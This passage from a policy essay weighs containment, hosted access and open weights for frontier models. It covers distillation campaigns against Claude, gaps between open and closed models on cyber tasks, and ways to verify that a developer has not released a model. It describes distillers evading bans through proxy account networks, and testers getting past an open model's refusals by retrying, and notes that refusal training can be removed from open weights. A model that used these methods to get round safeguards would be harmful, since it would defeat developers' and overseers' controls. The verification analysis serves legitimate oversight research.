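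This argument counts strongly against long containment. Suppose a developer keeps three generations of models to itself, and then it or a rival sells a fourth-generation model. Schools, courts and security teams would have to adjust all at once to a change they could have met in four stages, without having practiced on the weaker models.

Releasing models in small steps works only if people can recover from the harm each step causes and the lessons carry over to the next model, and neither is guaranteed. Frequent releases also don't ensure small steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has recorded came in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer can respond to a large jump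 by gradually widening access to a single model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That seems to fit the argument for small steps better than sticking to a release schedule.

Another objection is that every hosted release gives rivals something to learn from.

### How a hosted service leaks ability

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude by generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

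Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the developers used proxy services, which resell access to foreign models. These services spread their traffic over many accounts and replace each one that gets banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request often looked harmless, but similar requests repeated tens of thousands of times, across accounts that shared payment methods and timing, revealed the campaigns.

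The distillers sought reasoning and grades as well as finished answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a given answer, which produces step-by-step training examples. Other requests were for Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that its model learns from Claude's judgement as well as its text. When Anthropic released a new model midway through MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

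The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, about nine times the total for the three earlier campaigns, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic described the more than 3,500 accounts behind this traffic as fraudulent.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on the chips they want. In its February account, Anthropic cites specific evidence for the attributions, including network addresses, request metadata that matched the profiles of senior staff, and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check the underlying records. The claim that large campaigns took place still seems credible, though the claim that they explain much of China's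 progress is weaker.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, Anson Ho estimates that distillation could cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though he calls the evidence patchy. Developers can collect enough data to do it, since distilling DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, can be done with around 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But distillation transfers some abilities better than others. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a mathematics test, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A much smaller model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA.

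Ho doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-model developers face. They would also still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* goes further, arguing that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to Moonshot's strongest model. Anthropic, however, wrote in February that the Chinese developers' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Ho's estimate that distillation provides a useful saving but falls well short of a full copy looks like the best guess, though the effect varies a good deal between models and skills.

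A distiller can only copy from a model it can query, so withholding a model prevents this copying. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that the protection would end within about a day of hosted release. Some of the protection may end earlier if the developer trains a public product on the withheld model's outputs, which is hard for outsiders to test for.

### What changes when the weights are public

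Most of a host's protections depend on controlling access to the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or run classifiers on their requests. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but according to AISI, people who have the weights can often remove it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026, occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

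A developer also can't know how capable its open model will become. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article. In Z.ai's own tests, this raised the score on ExploitBench, which measures attempts to attack hardened software, from 24.4% to 54.4%. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so in principle anyone with similar skills, chips and training tasks could have made the same improvement without telling anyone. Tests before publication therefore give a rough measure of the capability that misusers would start with, and later training can increase it.

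In July 2026, American and British government testers found that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choosing, on none of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. This suggested that the alarm about open models was greater than the threat justified. A few weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with nearly the best cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

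His warning has held up better than the reassurance. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before the corrected version reaches users. According to an October 2026 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim had only to click once. The model did not have to discover these flaws, because Mozilla had already found and repaired them. But after a fix is published, defenders depend on having some time before attackers catch up.

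Open weights help defenders as well. A hospital or bank that isn't allowed to send its code to another company can run the model on its own machines to check the code for flaws. Researchers can study the weights directly, test whether a safeguard survives further training, and repeat an experiment years later on an identical model. AISI's model transparency team depends for some of its work on this kind of access, which no hosted service offers in full.

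Open models also put pressure on prices, because any company with suitable computers can run the same weights and compete for customers. For one of AISI's long hacking tests, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says that for many routine tasks cheaper models are good enough and can cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). (Attackers save money too.)

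Even if a model's weights are free, most people would still have to rent the model from a host, so poorer users would benefit through lower prices and a choice of hosts. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion weights, which would take up about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a personal computer has. In time, these users may also get a model they can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less.

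### Two arguments about openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) before today's language models existed. He considered openness about source code, research, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought its near-term effects would be mostly good, because sharing an existing idea costs little and lets more people use it.

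Bostrom was less sure about the long term. Openness makes it less likely that one group will monopolise advanced AI, but it also narrows the gap between competitors. A developer with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on extra safety work and still finish first. If openness cuts the lead to one month, the same delay would let a rival overtake it, and that rival may be less careful. Bostrom therefore considered openness about safety methods much safer than openness about capabilities.

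That still seems right, with one complication. In 2026 the strongest open models mostly come from developers behind the frontier, so a leading company can't prevent strong open models from existing by keeping its weights private. It can only decide whether the strongest one is its own. Withholding can lengthen the company's lead, for instance by preventing rivals from distilling its model, but it doesn't restore the monopoly that Bostrom's critics of openness might want or fear.

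In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should look at marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. To find it, an assessor identifies a specific threat, describes the existing danger and defences, looks for evidence of added harm, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainty. Most of the studies they reviewed skipped some of these steps. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time.

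The method was better than comparing an open model with a world that contained no dangerous information, but its conclusion about hacking dates from early 2024, when open models were poor at it. Repeating the analysis with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox attacks would give a more worrying answer.

The method's result also depends on the baseline. If Kimi K3 is already public, publishing a slightly stronger model adds only the difference in risk between the two. The next developer can say the same about its own slightly stronger model. Each release may pass the test while the total risk rises a lot, so an assessor should also compare each new model with what was public on a fixed earlier date.

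### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the strongest open model available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model could count as a match even if its estimated score was somewhat lower. Requiring it to have the higher estimated score would have raised the average lag to six months.

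AISI reported in July 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack without help, including a 32-step exercise that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on these networks as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer exercises, and none of the networks had active defenders.

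The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. AISI placed DeepSeek V4-Pro about five months behind on the short cyber tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same model across five fields and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Developers may also train their models with well-known public benchmarks in mind. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although outside companies may host open models poorly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

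These numbers are averages over models that developers released, so they don't show how long it would take to copy a particular model. The lag for individual advances varies widely. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, a capable open reasoning model followed in four months, although it did not fully catch up, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

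The measured lag starts at release, but a developer may have used the model internally for months by then. The measure also excludes withheld models, which Epoch AI gives as one reason its estimate may be too low. Developers of open models had access to hosted frontier models throughout. They could not distil the best model if it stayed contained, so they might take longer to match it.

The delay from withholding a model may also be shorter, because another company may sell an equally strong model before an open one exists. Customers would then get the ability through hosted access long before anyone could download it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, from different companies, both brought large jumps in the same month.

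General scores are a poor guide to a model's dangerous skills. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks but failed to run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Its strong general scores therefore did not refute Amodei's estimate.

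### How much time withholding buys

A simple model shows how these lags combine with the risk of theft. Suppose that rivals match a withheld model after *L* months, and that until then the weights leak at a constant rate of *h* a month. Protection lasts until a leak or a match, whichever comes first. The chance that no leak has happened by month *t* is e^(−*ht*). Adding up that chance over every moment from 0 to *L* gives the expected protected time in months:

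(1 − e^(−*hL*)) / *h*

| Assumed leak rate | Rivals match after 4 months | Rivals match after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.05 (about 45% chance of a leak within a year) | 3.6 months | 9.0 months |
| *h* = 0.2 (about 91% chance of a leak within a year) | 2.8 months | 4.5 months |

The leak rates are assumptions, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The table shows that the benefit of better security depends on the length of the lead, and vice versa. If rivals are only four months behind, cutting the leak rate from 0.2 to 0.05 adds less than a month of protection, since they will catch up soon anyway. With a twelve-month lead, the same cut adds four and a half months. But even a long lead gives little protection if the developer can't guard its weights.

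The formula can also estimate what containment adds to hosted access. Suppose rivals would need seven months to match a contained model but five months if they could distil it from a hosted service. With *h* = 0.05, the expected protected time is 5.9 months with containment and 4.4 months with hosting. On these assumptions, containment adds about a month and a half during which nobody else has the ability without the developer's safeguards. It also keeps the model away from customers who would misuse the hosted version, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

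Real leaks are more complicated than the calculation assumes. A spy agency that steals the weights may use them secretly, which does less immediate damage than posting them online but is harder to notice. The leak rate probably rises as more staff and partners gain access, and it may rise faster when a model becomes famous. The calculation also treats every protected month as equally useful, but a month only helps if people use it. Project Glasswing found flaws quickly, but the Firefox attacks exploit the delay between writing a repair and delivering it. Delivering repairs faster could help as much as several extra months of secrecy.

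### Which facts would favour each path

Containment makes most sense when a single misuse could cause an irreversible catastrophe, rivals are far behind, and the developer can guard the weights. It also requires some outside check on the developer, because internal use carries dangers too. If a small, identifiable group, such as software makers, can use the model to fix weaknesses, releasing it only to them keeps most of the protection and makes better use of the time before rivals catch up.

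Hosted access is the better choice when the likely harms are recoverable, the developer catches most misuse early, and distillation passes on little of the dangerous skill. Evidence that outside testers regularly find serious faults would strengthen the case for it. The case for open weights is strongest when a model adds little to what people can already download, defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers, and control by a few companies is the greater danger. Strong evidence that later training could not restore or add dangerous abilities would also support open weights, but the history of GLM-5.3 suggests that it can.

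For hacking, the measured lag of several months is a reason to delay release rather than withhold a model permanently. Publishing a frontier model's weights immediately would deprive defenders of the time they have to prepare. This reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to biology or other fields, where nobody has measured the lag in the same way and defenders may need years to prepare.

The table below compares the four arrangements for a single model. It assumes that no thief gets the weights.

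| | Containment | Limited release | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The developer can stop all use, though finished work remains | The developer can cut off partners, who keep the outputs | The developer can ban customers or end the service; outputs and distilled models remain | None once others have copies |
| Misuse | By staff, or by the model's own agents | Also by partners or people who get into their accounts | By any customer who gets past the safeguards | By anyone with enough computers, who can remove the safeguards |
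| Concentration of power | Highest: one organisation has all the use | High: the developer chooses who shares the benefit | Moderate: many people benefit, on the developer's terms | Lowest, though owners of many chips can use the model more |
| Outside scrutiny | Only what the developer permits or insiders reveal | Partners can test the model, within their contracts | Anyone with an account can test behaviour but not inspect the weights | Anyone with the computers can test behaviour and inspect the weights |
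| Ease of verification | Hard: a checker must establish that no outsider has access or a copy | Hard: a checker must also confirm who the partners are and what they can do | Mixed: anyone can see that a service exists, but not which weights produce its answers | Easy to confirm publication; impossible to trace every later copy |

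## Turning a promise into claims that can be checked

Suppose a developer says it has not released its strongest model. An outsider could disprove this by producing a copy of the weights or a customer who has used the model. No single discovery could confirm it, because a release could have happened on any computer in the world. Weights are also easy to hide, since a model the size of GLM-5.3 fits on one hard disk.

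A verifier, the party that checks, can't establish much by testing the products on public sale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that such tests miss private uses of a model. A dishonest provider might also recognise the tests and fake the responses.

The working paper is mainly about treaties between states, but its approach suits companies too. It adapts the method of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a state's declarations are correct and complete. The developer would be the prover, the party that claims to keep the commitment. It would declare where the copies of the model are, who uses them and which models it has built from them. The verifier would test whether each entry is true and look for anything missing. Completeness matters for a promise not to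 release a model because the promise concerns what the company has not done. An accurate list of ten copies does little to show that the company kept its promise if there is an eleventh. Correctness is enough for some other promises, such as a promise to run a particular model for customers, because the company only has to prove that it does so.

### Six claims

A verifier can split a full non-release commitment into six claims, each with its own evidence.

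| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights is accounted for | A register of copies that agrees with storage inventories, access records and the amount of data leaving the system | A backup, a partner's server or a thief's disk holds a copy that is not on the register |
| No outsider can query the model | Account lists, network rules, request logs, and attempts to get in from outside | A contractor's login reaches the model, or the developer quietly gives a partner access |
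| No released model derives from it | Records of the starting weights and training data of every released model | The developer sells a compressed copy, or a model trained on the withheld model's outputs |
| Internal use stays within agreed limits | Request logs, lists of what staff and agents may do, and interviews | Staff use the model for a banned purpose, or its agents run without the agreed monitoring |
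| No undeclared compute runs it | An inventory of AI chips and an account of the work they did | The model runs on a server that the verifier has not been told about |
| Copies said to be deleted are gone | Witnessed erasure, destroyed disks or encryption keys, and backup records | Someone restores the model from a forgotten backup |

A developer can satisfy most of these claims and still break the commitment. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview through a flaw could use the model without having a copy. Training a product on Model 2's data would make the third claim false even if the developer controlled every copy and login.

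A developer that wanted to cheat would violate whichever claim the verifier checked worst. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the verifier's overall chance of catching a violation as roughly its chance for the claim it checks worst. If a verifier would catch 95% of breaches of five claims but only 20% of restored backups, a developer that knew this could restore a backup and face about a 20% chance of being caught.

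Deletion is probably the hardest claim to support. A verifier can watch someone wipe a disk, but the wiped disk doesn't show whether anyone made copies earlier. The evidence is therefore only as reliable as the register of copies the developer kept before the deletion.

Undeclared compute is hard to detect when it is used to run a finished model, which takes far fewer chips than developing one. Baker and colleagues concentrate on work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, about what developing a frontier model takes. Ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold GLM-5.3's weights, which take up roughly 750 gigabytes. The working paper acknowledges that such small-scale use could fall within the measurement error of power sensors and involve too few people for whistleblowers to be a reliable check. It suggests that security features built into the chips, or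 devices that intercept the data passing between them, might still detect it.

### Three levels of suspicion

How much evidence a verifier needs depends on whether it suspects honest mistakes by a developer, concealment by a company, or concealment by a state. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits of AI companies. These levels match the three suspicions fairly well, and auditors take less on trust at the higher levels.

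An honest developer may forget a backup or leave an old account open, but it doesn't forge its records. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks or months sending the model inputs, reading company documents and interviewing key staff. They largely trust the company's statements, so they can't detect undisclosed systems or differences between what the documents say and what staff do, which is where honest mistakes often lie. AAL-2 suits an honest developer better because auditors work for months and rely mainly on direct evidence, including samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and reports of past incidents. They can catch negligence, but they still assume that the company isn't deceiving them and that their samples are typical.

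That assumption fails if a company is hiding something, because the company would steer auditors away from it. At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system or decision, have full access to the models' internals, and monitor computing use continuously over several years. The funding must come from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues expect this to reveal most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs. But they say that anyone who believes the company would cheat at every opportunity still shouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. A small amount of computing, such as ten chips in a side room, could fall below the auditors' agreed threshold.

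AAL-4 is meant to withstand a state, which can do things that a company usually can't, such as ordering a chip maker to build in a back door or threatening employees who talk. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would make unannounced inspections, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to insiders who report unaccounted-for computing power or theft. The aim is to detect even fairly small hidden training runs and uses of a model.

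Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. The AAL-4 figure may well be too low, since nobody has built such a system. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as achievable and AAL-4 as infeasible. They suggested that with quick investment AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027.

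Checks need to be timely as well as thorough. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want warnings to be reliable and to come before a violator gains any meaningful advantage. A verifier could have weeks or months to detect a hidden training run, but would have to notice someone posting a copy of the weights online before the upload finished. Evidence that the developer can prevent copying is therefore more useful than evidence that it would discover a copy later.

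### Fixing a model's identity with a hash

All six claims refer to "the model", so the two sides need a way to agree on which set of weights they mean without the verifier seeing the weights. They can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct a set of weights from its hash.

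When the commitment begins, the developer computes a hash of the weights and gives it to the verifier. Months later, a computer that both sides trust can read the weights where they are stored, compute the hash again and compare the two. The verifier sees only the hash, which is 64 characters long. Because the files are very large, the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) cuts the data into chunks, hashes them in parallel and hashes the joined list of results, so the final hash depends on every chunk and on their order.

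Cryptographers call a sealed choice of this kind a commitment, and they require it to have two properties. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define these as binding, which means that the developer can't later pass off a different model as the committed one, and hiding, which means that the commitment reveals nothing about the model. A plain hash is binding, but it hides only what nobody can guess. An outsider can't guess billions of weights. A short request in a log is another matter, because an outsider could hash thousands of likely requests and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the data before hashing it. (For weights, the random number also stops a thief from using the published hash to prove to a buyer that a stolen copy is genuine.)

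A matching hash shows that a file is the one the developer committed to, but not how many other copies exist or whether the developer committed to the right file. A dishonest developer could hash a weak model and label it as its strongest, so the verifier would also want to run the committed model and compare its scores with those the developer has reported.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's hash completely. It adjusts the weights, and changing even one weight by the smallest possible amount produces a hash that looks unrelated to the old one. The hashes of a model and its fine-tuned version look as different as those of two companies' models, even if the two versions answer almost every question the same way. Compressing a model, merging it with another, or saving identical weights in a different file format also changes the hash completely.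 If two hashes differ, the verifier learns almost nothing about whether one model came from the other. A commitment that defined the withheld model by its hash alone would therefore not cover models derived from it.

To cover derivatives, the verifier needs a record of how the developer made each released model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to produce one during training. At each step, a program records compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, along with a hash of the training data. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can later remove or alter a step unnoticed. Rerunning randomly chosen steps then shows whether they give the recorded result. With this chain of records, a verifier could see whether a product's training started from the withheld weights. It could also check whether particular outputs of the withheld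 model appeared in the training data, although rewording them would probably defeat an exact search.

Liu and Sharma tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training one with 2.02 billion took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. GLM-5.3 is more than 350 times larger. The practical version of the method also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the records, which may be reasonable for a developer that merely makes mistakes but is a strong assumption about a state. Without a trustworthy record, a verifier has to look for signs of the withheld model in the product's behaviour.

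### How much a sample can show

A company's logs of internal use may contain many millions of requests, so a verifier would normally check a random sample. Let *p* be the share of logged requests that break the rule, and *q* the chance that a check recognises a bad request when it sees one. Each sampled request then has a chance *pq* of producing a detection, and the chance of at least one detection in *n* samples is

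1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

If 0.1% of requests break the rule and a check catches a bad one 90% of the time, *pq* is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. For a 95% chance of at least one detection, (1 − 0.0009)^*n* must fall to 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9991, or about 3,330 requests. More generally, *n* is approximately 3/(*pq*) for the same 95% chance. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the log, so 3,330 requests are about as effective for a log of a billion as for a log of a million.

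Sampling therefore takes few checks when violations are common, but it works poorly when they are rare. If only 10 requests out of 10 million break the rule, the verifier would have to check about 29% of the log, or 2.9 million requests, for the same 95% chance of catching at least one. If there is only one bad request, checking the entire log gives a 90% chance of catching it. A verifier could use sampling to find out whether staff routinely use a model for banned work. But copying out the weights may take only one successful attempt, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

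The arithmetic also applies only to use that the developer logged. Suppose the log covers 80% of all use, and a verifier samples 3,330 logged requests and finds no violations. The verifier can be fairly confident that at most about 0.1% of the logged requests broke the rule, but the unlogged 20% could all have broken it, and sampling more of the log would not reveal that. Someone who wanted to hide a violation would keep it out of the log, so the verifier has to establish that the log is complete, for instance by comparing it with how much work the chips did.

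The developer must also fix the contents of the log before it learns which entries the verifier will choose. It could first give the verifier a hash of each entry, then let the verifier choose entries from that list. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services, uses the same order. The provider commits to its model in advance and returns a commitment to some of its calculations with each answer. The auditor waits until it has received an answer before revealing that it was not an ordinary customer and demanding proof.

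Baker and colleagues estimate that storing logs would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the logs may contain medical records or state secrets, and some customers pay for a service that keeps no data. One solution in the working paper is for the verifier to choose entries by their hashes, without seeing the contents, and for the developer to store only those entries for later analysis. But a developer that knew the choices while it was still answering requests might treat the chosen requests differently.

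### False alarms

A check that sometimes flags honest requests can produce more false alarms than real detections. If the check in the example above also flags 1% of honest requests, 3,330 samples will produce about 33 false alarms and 3 real detections. The verifier would have to look more closely at all 36 before accusing anyone.

Running the same request twice can also produce different outputs, even when nobody is cheating. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) compared honest responses, word fragment by word fragment, with reruns of the same requests on a trusted server. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of the responses contained at least one difference, because small numerical differences between runs can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. A verifier who treated any mismatch as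 evidence of cheating would accuse every developer within a few requests.

False alarms also add up when a verifier keeps checking. If each weekly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest developer has about a 41% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine evidence across responses under a rule that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. That guarantee holds only while the requests and equipment resemble those used to set the rule. Keeping false alarms this rare also makes leaks harder to detect, and some slow leaks went unnoticed for all 250 responses in a test.

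The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what follows an alarm. *CertClaim* (2026), a method for testing whether a coding service runs the model it advertises, limits false accusations for every configuration the provider is allowed to use, since an accusation could end a contract or start a legal investigation. A verifier can tolerate more false alarms if the first response is only a question. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification, then investigating the suspicious area more intensively, and only in extreme cases demanding that the prover switch off some of its computers.

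### Proof and trade secrets

The evidence that would best convince a verifier is also what a developer most wants to protect. Weights, training data and code are very valuable to competitors, and detailed security records would help a thief. If the verifier took away a copy of the weights to examine, an outsider would then have the weights, which the commitment was supposed to prevent.

Brundage and colleagues suggest one answer, which is for auditors to work on company premises or on monitored devices, inside testing environments that stop sensitive material from leaving. The environments should also stop the company from watching the tests, or it could train its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out evaluation software that protects both sides, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

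The two sides can also limit how much information a check reveals. A test whose only output is "pass" or "fail" reveals one bit, while a large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few thousand characters could reveal an algorithm or some training data. But a verifier who sees only "fail" can't tell whether there was a violation or a fault in the test, so an investigation would usually require the developer to reveal more than a routine check does.

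In principle, cryptography could remove much of the conflict. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, for example that a committed model produced a particular answer. But these proofs are slow. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of Llama 2, a family from 2023. At 100 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds by having the prover commit to a record of the whole calculation and reveal only a few randomly chosen parts. This gives the verifier statistical evidence rather than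 a full proof, which may be a sensible compromise for routine checks.

Even a perfect proof covers only the statement the two sides chose. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer who knew the test questions in advance could train a model that scored over 99% on them but less than 30% on new questions of the same kind. A cryptographic proof of the first score would still be valid. To avoid this, the developer has to commit to the model before the auditor tests it on data the developer has never seen.

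## Tracking every copy of the weights

A hash identifies the weights a commitment covers, but a verifier also has to know where the copies are. The developer makes the first copies before the model is finished. Most later copies are routine, such as files on storage servers, working copies in the memory of chips, and backups. A register has to track each copy until someone deletes it.

### From training to deletion

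Chips sometimes fail during training, so the developer regularly saves the model's state as a checkpoint from which training can restart. A 90-day run that saved one every three hours would produce 720 checkpoints. The developer may overwrite most of them, but those from the last days of training are nearly as capable as the finished model. An outsider could compare the training log, which lists each save, with the files in storage. The log would not show a checkpoint that an engineer copied to another disk by hand.

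Once the finished weights are in storage, the verifier can inspect a list of files, their hashes, and the logs of who opened them. But the list covers only the machines the developer declares. *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expects developers to confine the weights to data centers. A search by hash also misses copies saved in a different format, so the verifier should look for any unexplained file large enough to contain the model.

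To run the model, servers load the weights into the memory of their chips. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, so each running copy is spread over several chips. A large developer may run hundreds of copies, and the number changes with demand. To track them, the developer can store the weights only in encrypted form and make each server request the decryption key before loading them. The log of key requests then works as a register of running copies. The log would not show a copy that someone took from a server's memory after decryption.

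Better chips could close that gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting weights against the most capable states, calls for AI chips that decrypt data only inside the chip and encrypt it again before the host computer can read it. Someone who took over the host would then get only encrypted data. Current commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the main processor for part of the protection, and manufacturers don't claim that their chips withstand physical attacks.

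Backups are easy to forget because software makes them automatically, often by copying a whole disk. An outsider could check the backup catalogue against the amount of storage the developer pays for. Some copies might appear in neither record, such as a duplicate that a cloud company's system made for its own purposes, or a copy on a faulty disk that a technician sent back to the manufacturer.

At the end, the developer can show a record of which disks it wiped or destroyed, with serial numbers and the names of witnesses. This record will omit any disk missing from the register it is based on.

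Copies are easier to track when the weights are kept in fewer places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that monitoring a deployed model is difficult because the monitor has to know about every copy in use. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and watching that center closely. The SL5 draft turns this into "weight enclaves", isolated networks that contain the weights and the machines that need them. An enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Enclaves at different facilities can't be directly networked, so staff would have to carry large files between them on encrypted disks.

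A verifier can track a few disks with serial numbers, signatures and receipts much more easily than traffic between thousands of servers. But the rule could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centers. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Known leaks

In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, with researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the files where anyone could download them. In January 2024 an employee of an early-access customer leaked a compressed version of a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak. Both developers had let copies of the weights leave their own systems. In a limited release where partners receive only outputs, the partners have no weights to leak, but people may still use the model without authorisation,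 as contractors did with Mythos Preview.

Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters) that the public record contains few thefts of weights by malicious actors. Alper also reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

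The short list is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because a spy agency would keep a theft quiet and the developer might not notice it or might not tell anyone. Khanna had to ask for this information, which suggests that Congress doesn't routinely receive it.

### Security levels

Descriptions of how well a developer guards its weights often use a five-level scale set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Rinberg and colleagues summarise the levels as follows.

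| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
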